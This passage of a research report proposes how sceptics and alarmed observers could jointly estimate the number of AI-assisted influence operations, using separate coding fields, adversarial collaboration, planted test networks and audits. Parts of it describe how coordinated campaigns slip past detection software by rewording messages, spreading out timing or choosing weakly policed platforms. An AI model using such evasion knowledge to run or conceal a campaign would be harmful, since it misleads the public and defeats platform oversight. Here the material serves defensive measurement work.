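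A sample designed to find operations would have to start with accounts. A platform could choose accounts at random and investigate each one using login and payment records, as it already does for suspicious accounts. This would catch some unreported operations. But an investigator would often need to see several connected accounts to recognise an operation, and a random sample might include only one.

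How a study weights its sample also determines what it can find. Sampling posts in proportion to their views is a sensible way to measure what audiences see, but it will almost certainly miss operations that have no audience. The "Tech and Tariffs" posts, most of which drew little or no response, would have had almost no chance of selection. Such a study could help settle an argument about reach, but it would be of little use for counting operations.

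The last obstacle is that a sample may contain no cases when cases are rare. Fact-checkers found no false or misleading posts in the Polish sample from LinkedIn. The ordinary margin of error put the true share between 0% and 1.1%, but the redrawing method gave a range of 0% to 0%, because redrawing from a sample with no cases always produces no cases. Influence operations are likely to be much rarer than false posts. If they account for one view in 10,000, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none. To be reasonably sure that the share is below one in 10,000, researchers would have to check about 30,000 posts without finding a case, and be able to recognise one if it appeared.

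## Building an estimate that sceptics and alarmed observers would both accept

Any estimate of the number of operations depends on choices about what to count and which cases to exclude, and a critic who dislikes the result can blame those choices. Sceptics and alarmed observers are more likely to accept a figure if they made the choices together, before either side knew whether these would raise or lower the total. Researchers have already tried most parts of such a procedure, though usually on other subjects.

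### A record that survives a dispute over the sponsor

A database entry that reads "Russian influence operation" combines several judgements, so a reader who doubts the word "Russian" has to reject the whole entry. Storing each judgement in its own field avoids this. The table shows one reasonable way to fill in ten fields for the campaign against American data centres that OpenAI exposed in June 2026.

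| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Posts and comic strips on X blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills |
| Coordination | Internal work reports describe invented personas, backup accounts and ways to hide the links between them |
| AI use | Step 3 of 5: ChatGPT produced the posts and comic strips |
| Sponsor | A private Chinese company ran the campaign; its client is unproven |
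| Likelihood | Coordination almost certain; the company's role likely; a government order not estimated |
| Confidence | High for coordination, moderate for the company, low for any client |
| Reach | No meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity |
| Evidence type | Technical and behavioural, mostly from private records |
| Reporter | OpenAI |
| Reporter's interest | OpenAI needs data centres, so it gains if opposition to them looks foreign |

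The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which blamed Beijing, would change the sponsor entry to Beijing, and a sceptic might change it to "unknown". Both would still be describing the same covert operation, which used AI to write its posts and reached hardly anyone. Information manipulation sets also separate an operation's activity from its sponsor.

Each claim needs its own likelihood and confidence ratings. OpenAI's evidence that the accounts worked together is much stronger than its evidence about the client, so a single rating would be too low for the first claim or too high for the second.

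Scala would also rate confidence separately from severity, the harm an activity could do if the analysts are right about it. A doubtful signal aimed at an election authority may deserve urgent monitoring, while a well-documented campaign that can do little harm may only need to be recorded. Analysts who use one rating for both risk overrating thin evidence because the subject is frightening.

The reporter's stake in a case is recorded for comparison and doesn't lower the case's rating. If judges reject 5% of the cases from reporters with no stake and 30% of those from reporters with one, readers can see how much having a stake matters.

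### Settling the rules before seeing the data

The procedure has six steps, and their order matters.

1. Both camps write down the definitions and thresholds, and publish them, before anyone sees the quarter's cases.
2. They apply the same rules to foreign, domestic and allied-government operations.
3. Judges from both camps code every case separately, without knowing who reported it.
4. A statistician from neither camp measures how often the judges agreed and publishes the result.
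5. Cases that still divide the judges stay in the estimate as a range.
6. Staff log every later change, with its date and the reason for it.

A case could enter the strict count if every judge thinks it at least 80% likely that the activity was covert and coordinated, and the permissive count if at least one judge thinks this at least 50% likely. Other cut-offs would work, as long as nobody can change them after seeing the totals. Emeksiz and colleagues used a similar pair of standards in their study of public warnings about cyberattacks. They accepted 129 links between a warning and a case on strict grounds, such as the same malware, and another 32 on looser ones, such as a shared geopolitical context. Their main findings held when they repeated the analysis with only the strict links.

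Swapping the names in a case is a quick test of whether the rules are even-handed. PRISONBREAK, the network that urged Iranians to overthrow their government, should get the same coding as a network that urged Israelis to revolt, if equally strong evidence linked that network to Tehran. The project that claimed to have faked Russian support for Roy Moore would qualify if the judges believed the claim, even though its organisers were American. The deepfake of James Talarico that Republicans openly ran as an advertisement would not qualify, and neither would a similar one that Democrats ran openly. A rule that admits only cases with a foreign actor fails this test.

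Judges who know that a case came from OpenAI, or from a group they distrust, may read the evidence differently. An assistant who doesn't judge cases can remove the name of whoever reported the case and, for the first round, the suspected country. The judges decide whether the activity was covert and coordinated, and only then see the evidence about who sponsored it. This won't always work, because anyone who follows the subject would recognise the Talarico video. The judges should guess who reported each case, so that the statistician can compare the cases they recognised with those they didn't.

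The assistant can also mix in decoys, such as a real group of activists who all post at the same hour, and hidden operations of known origin, such as the test networks described below. The published results would then show which judges call every decoy an operation and which reject even the known operations.

Simple percentages make agreement between judges look better than it is. Two people independently checked the entries in the data of Emeksiz and colleagues, and agreed on 84.5% of 251 checks before anyone settled their differences. But they passed most entries, so they would often have agreed by luck. If each of the remaining checks was a pass from one person and a fail from the other, split evenly, each person passed about 85% of entries. Two people who passed 85% of entries at random would agree about 75% of the time. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

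kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.845 − 0.752) ÷ (1 − 0.752), or just under 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges of influence operations should publish both raw and corrected agreement for each field, because they will probably agree more about coordination than about sponsors, and readers should know by how much.

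Analysts could not name the sponsor of Storm-1516 until partway through 2026, and a revision log would have helped in that case. The log would record the old and new entries, the date of the change and the new evidence. Anyone comparing two editions could then see that a sponsor's total had changed because an old entry had been revised.

### What adversarial collaboration has achieved

The model for this procedure is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side's view over their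 own. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, and none thought the work was worse than their other research.

These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method but concluded in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds", and the figures support him. Neither camp is likely to convert the other, so the realistic aim is a number that both will endorse.

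The closest precedent comes from misinformation research, where two groups disagreed about whether reminding Americans to think about accuracy improves what Republicans choose to share. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* pooled 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 ways, so neither group could pick the analysis it preferred. The reminders improved Republicans' choices in all 70 analyses, and worked significantly less well for Republicans than for Democrats in half of them. The groups had settled whether the reminders help Republicans, and narrowed their disagreement about the difference between the parties to a known set of analytic choices.

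A more ambitious project tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly at the back of the brain, while global neuronal workspace theory gives a central part to the prefrontal cortex at the front. Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions and the pass/fail criteria, according to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Neutral teams then scanned or recorded the brains of 256 people. The analysts tuned their methods on a third of the sample and tested them on the rest, so they could not adjust the methods to fit the final result.

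The results challenged key claims of both theories, and the argument continued. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the project declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The New York Times (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, doubted that the project meaningfully tested the theories. Lau helped write an open letter against the project, which 124 experts signed. Much of the letter attacked integrated information theory as pseudoscience.

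If sceptics and alarmed observers agree on rules for making the estimate, a third camp may still reject those rules. That camp might be researchers who think domestic politicians are the real problem, or people who distrust anyone who cooperates with platforms. The two camps can reduce this risk by inviting outsiders to criticise the rules before the data arrive, while the rules are still easy to change.

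Adversarial collaboration seems to work better on narrow questions. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied a dispute about how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. Language models sorted the competing claims and proposed experiments, which the researchers refined into two. When both camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The project did not compare this approach with an ordinary collaboration, so the convergence may not be due to the models. But the question was narrow enough for two experiments to answer. Whether one team ran a particular set of 40 accounts is a similarly narrow question, unlike whether the threat is overstated.

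Sceptics and alarmed observers should promise in writing to publish each quarterly estimate, whatever the result. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), a template for disputes in philosophy and physics, lets collaborators publish only once they have met a condition for progress that they agreed at the start. Adopting that rule here would be a mistake, because it would suppress the estimates for the quarters in which the two camps disagreed most.

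### Measuring what investigators miss

Careful coding improves the list of known cases but doesn't show how many operations investigators miss. To measure that, somebody has to hide a known number of operations and count how many the investigators find.

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence does something similar every year or so. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), its researchers published 126 posts on non-political subjects from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, then paid commercial sellers for likes, comments, shares and followers. They traced the purchases to 30,011 fake accounts and checked five weeks later how many had gone.

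| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% |
| X | 82% |
| YouTube | 55% |
| Bluesky | 55% |
| Facebook | 39% |
| Instagram | 22% |
| TikTok | 4% |

The 50.4% average is far above the 13% of the previous test in 2024. But it gives each of the seven platforms equal weight, so it is not the share of all 30,011 accounts that disappeared. If most of the accounts were on TikTok, the platforms would have removed far fewer than half.

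These percentages can't simply serve as detection rates for influence operations. The sellers' accounts mostly promote cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material, and are much cruder than personas that a network builds over months. But a platform may look harder for a foreign government than for someone selling likes. Removing an account also doesn't mean that anyone recognised a campaign behind it.

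In a better test, auditors would plant small networks that behave like influence operations. Suppose they plant 20 in a quarter and investigators list nine. The estimated detection rate is 45%, but with only 20 networks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. If the same investigators listed 46 real operations, the estimated total would be about 100, with a plausible range of 67 to 200. Planting 80 networks would roughly halve the uncertainty in the detection rate, but would cost four times as much and require four times as many fake accounts.

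#### The ethical limits

Test networks deceive people, so their designers have to keep the deception harmless. The accounts in a network could post arguments about the bus routes of an invented town, without mentioning any real person, party or election. The network should be small and have a fixed end date, and the auditors should hold a full list of its accounts. A platform's managers can consent to the test without telling its investigators when it will happen, as companies do when they hire people to try to break into their computers. Using an invented town makes the test less realistic, because arguments about it wouldn't attract the teams that look for foreign interference.

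Users can't consent to an experiment that depends on their not knowing about it. In 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there, some in the voices of invented people such as a rape survivor. Users were angry, and the researchers decided not to publish. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes a safer approach, in which volunteers discussed politics with AI bots on a private copy of the social network Mastodon. The volunteers misjudged which accounts were bots 58% of the time. But a private server has no platform investigators, so this approach can measure only what users notice.

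Buying fake engagement also funds the sellers. The NATO centre's purchases were tiny, but one seller it used, apparently based in Russia, had received an estimated $265,000 from all its customers over two years.

Tests can end up in the statistics they are supposed to correct. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the Notre Dame experiment as harm involving AI, in an entry titled *AI Bots Deceive Social Media Users in Political Discourse, Study Finds* (2024). Auditors should therefore give database editors a list of the test networks after each test.

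#### Simulated campaigns

Researchers can test detection software without deceiving anyone by inserting invented campaigns into a copy of real data. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They inserted campaigns written by a language model into the collection and ran several kinds of detection software on it.

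Software that looks for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread out their timing or dropped the links. Software that compares the meaning of messages across languages found the loud campaigns, even in translation, but missed the quiet ones. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) quotes researchers who say platforms can recognise AI-run accounts by how they behave together, for example by quickly reinforcing one another. The earlier failures suggest caution, because operators who know about this method can slow down.

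The software's false alarms also fell unevenly on channels with different political perspectives, so an estimate that relied on it could wrongly make one side of a war look more deceptive than the other. Judges should ask for a separate error rate for each side. Even then, some "false" alarms may be correct, since nobody knows which of the 195 real channels were secretly working together.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built an entirely simulated Telegram, in which language models wrote for every channel. All the detectors failed on it because the simulated messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the planted campaigns no longer stood out. Researchers could face the same problem if they measured detection on another network populated entirely by language models, such as the one Olejnik and colleagues built.

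#### Confidential audits

Auditors need to see a company's files to learn what it found and chose not to publish, because test networks don't show this. Each camp could choose one auditor. Both auditors would sign a confidentiality agreement and read the records of every influence operation the company had banned in a given quarter. They would publish only totals, including how many operations the company banned, how many it described in public and how many of its attributions they would have made from the same records.

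The totals would give the share of cases the company published, and the auditors could report whether those cases were typical of the ones it did not publish. Auditors who visited several companies could also spot duplicates, such as the two reports on the International Burke Institute, without revealing any user's identity to a competitor.

An audit of the accounts a company noticed can't show what the company missed, so the audit should also include accounts that were left alone. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin group that monitors elections, found 735 TikTok accounts impersonating parties or candidates around five elections. TikTok removed 78.9% of them, about 580 accounts, after the group reported them, so it had missed many accounts that it was willing to remove. The group's figures can't give a detection rate, because only TikTok knows how many similar accounts it had already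 removed.

### A specimen quarterly estimate

Suppose the 58 hypothetical cases from the last section all date from one quarter, and two judges from each camp have coded them. All four judges accept 46 cases as covert and coordinated, reject three, and disagree on nine. As before, they firmly attribute 20 cases to foreign states and can't settle the attribution of 15 others. The detection rate comes from the 20 test networks.

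| What the figure measures | Strict | Permissive | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known influence operations | 46 | 55 | Account records showing whether the nine disputed groups were genuine activists |
| Operations in which AI use is shown | 21 | 37 | Developers' logs for 16 cases that judges could assess only from the finished text or images |
| Operations with a foreign state behind them | 20 | 35 | Payments, contracts or orders in the 15 disputed cases |
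| Operations in Category 4 or higher on the Breakout Scale | 4 | 7 | Proof of whether the outlets that repeated three of the stories were real news organisations |
| All operations, including those nobody found | About 100 (67–200) | About 120 (80–240) | More test networks, or more realistic ones |

A press release could read: "Judges from both camps accepted 46 influence operations this quarter and disputed nine more. At least 20 had a foreign state behind them, and at least four reached mainstream media. Investigators probably missed dozens of others."

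A sceptic might accept the permissive figure for AI use, on the grounds that everyone uses chatbots now, but insist on the strict one for foreign states, so the two columns don't correspond to the two camps. Money is most usefully spent on the disputed cases. If one platform holds the account records for six of the nine disputed groups, a single audit could resolve most of the difference between 46 and 55.

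The range in the bottom row is embarrassingly wide, and a politician could quote the 240 without the 67. Publishing only the known cases would avoid that, but readers would then take 46 for the true number. The judges should also decide in advance what would count as growth. A cautious rule would be to announce an increase only if the new range lay entirely above the old one. With ranges this wide, they could rarely announce an increase, which probably reflects how little anyone can know about quarterly trends.

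### Objections

Some critics would call this false balance, since one camp may be wrong and the procedure still gives it half the seats. Seats don't decide the result directly, but the thresholds above give extreme judges too much power. A sceptic who rejected everything would reduce the strict count to zero, and an alarmed judge who accepted everything would push the permissive count to 58. The decoys and test networks are the main defence. The camps can agree beforehand to set aside any judge who does badly on them, and to require judges to state what evidence is missing whenever they reject a case. These rules still wouldn't catch a judge who is fair on easy cases and partisan on hard ones.

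People may also take part in bad faith. Participants told Isch and colleagues to choose opponents carefully, involve a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust and write agreements that work "almost as a contract". The arbiters they interviewed sometimes had to pause meetings or negotiate with each side separately. The researchers also suspect that scholars who doubt their own theories avoid such projects, and suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a view when its leaders refuse. If a camp walks out, the others should publish the rules, the coding so far and the reasons each side gave, though a party that expects to lose can still stay away and call the estimate rigged.

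Operators would learn something from published rules. In the survey by Smith and Bateman, three respondents doubted whether anyone should share detailed guidance on investigations openly, because malicious actors could use it. Operators would learn little from the definitions and thresholds, and nothing useful from knowing that the cut-off is 80%. The signals that investigators use to find accounts would help operators much more, and auditors can check those in private. Detection rates for individual platforms would be more useful to operators than the thresholds but less useful than the signals. Operators could use a table with TikTok at 4% and X at 82% to choose a platform, but publishing it also puts pressure on TikTok, and the NATO centre has published such figures since 2019.

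Privacy is harder to protect. Some of the people in the files will be genuine activists, and a shared record of suspects could become a tool for watching dissidents. Scala would limit what data analysts collect, what they may use it for and who can see it. The auditors could keep the account names while the public record holds only descriptions and totals. To avoid repeating Hamilton 68's mistake, the auditors should also tell anyone who asks whether their account is on the list, and hear challenges to its inclusion.

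Cost is less of an objection to coding the cases than to the other work. Four judges spending three hours each per case would need 696 hours a quarter for 58 cases, which is less than two full-time jobs. Audits and test networks would cost much more. So would arguing about the rules, since most participants in adversarial collaborations found them harder than ordinary projects. Language models could sort evidence and claims, as they did for Mellers and colleagues. The organisers would have to avoid models made by the companies whose reports they are judging, or at least check that another model gives the same result.

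Companies may refuse to take part. When the NATO centre contacted the platforms about its findings, only TikTok replied. It removed the fake activity on the posts the researchers had shown it but left similar activity on the others. In the USC account, Luceri, one of the researchers, points out that removing bots aggressively could reduce a platform's number of active users. Companies also have legal duties to their users, and some would worry that an audit might expose mistaken bans.

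The organisers can publicly list each company as "took part" or "declined". If a company won't open its files, they can ask only how many operations it banned, which it may still be willing to disclose. If it does neither, the judges can still code its published cases, but with lower confidence wherever the evidence is private. This would not penalise a company that publishes nothing, so the procedure would probably work best for companies that are already the most open.

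### Disagreements that would remain

Even if every company cooperated, the estimate would not show whether anyone changed their mind, because the record stops at reach.

The estimate would also not cover operators unlike any of the test networks. If a careful team runs local models, avoids every known mistake and talks to people in private groups, planting test arguments about bus routes won't reveal how often such teams escape detection. Alarmed observers could reasonably say that the true number is above the top of the range, and sceptics could answer that nobody has shown that more than a few such teams exist.

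The judges would still start with different priors, so the sponsors of some operations would stay in dispute for years. Sceptics and alarmed observers would also still disagree about whether to publicise cases that almost nobody saw.

Sceptics and alarmed observers would also disagree about how worried to be. A sceptic could point out that at least 48 of the 55 possible operations in the specimen never got beyond social media. An alarmed observer could reply that four did in just three months, and that others may have gone undetected.
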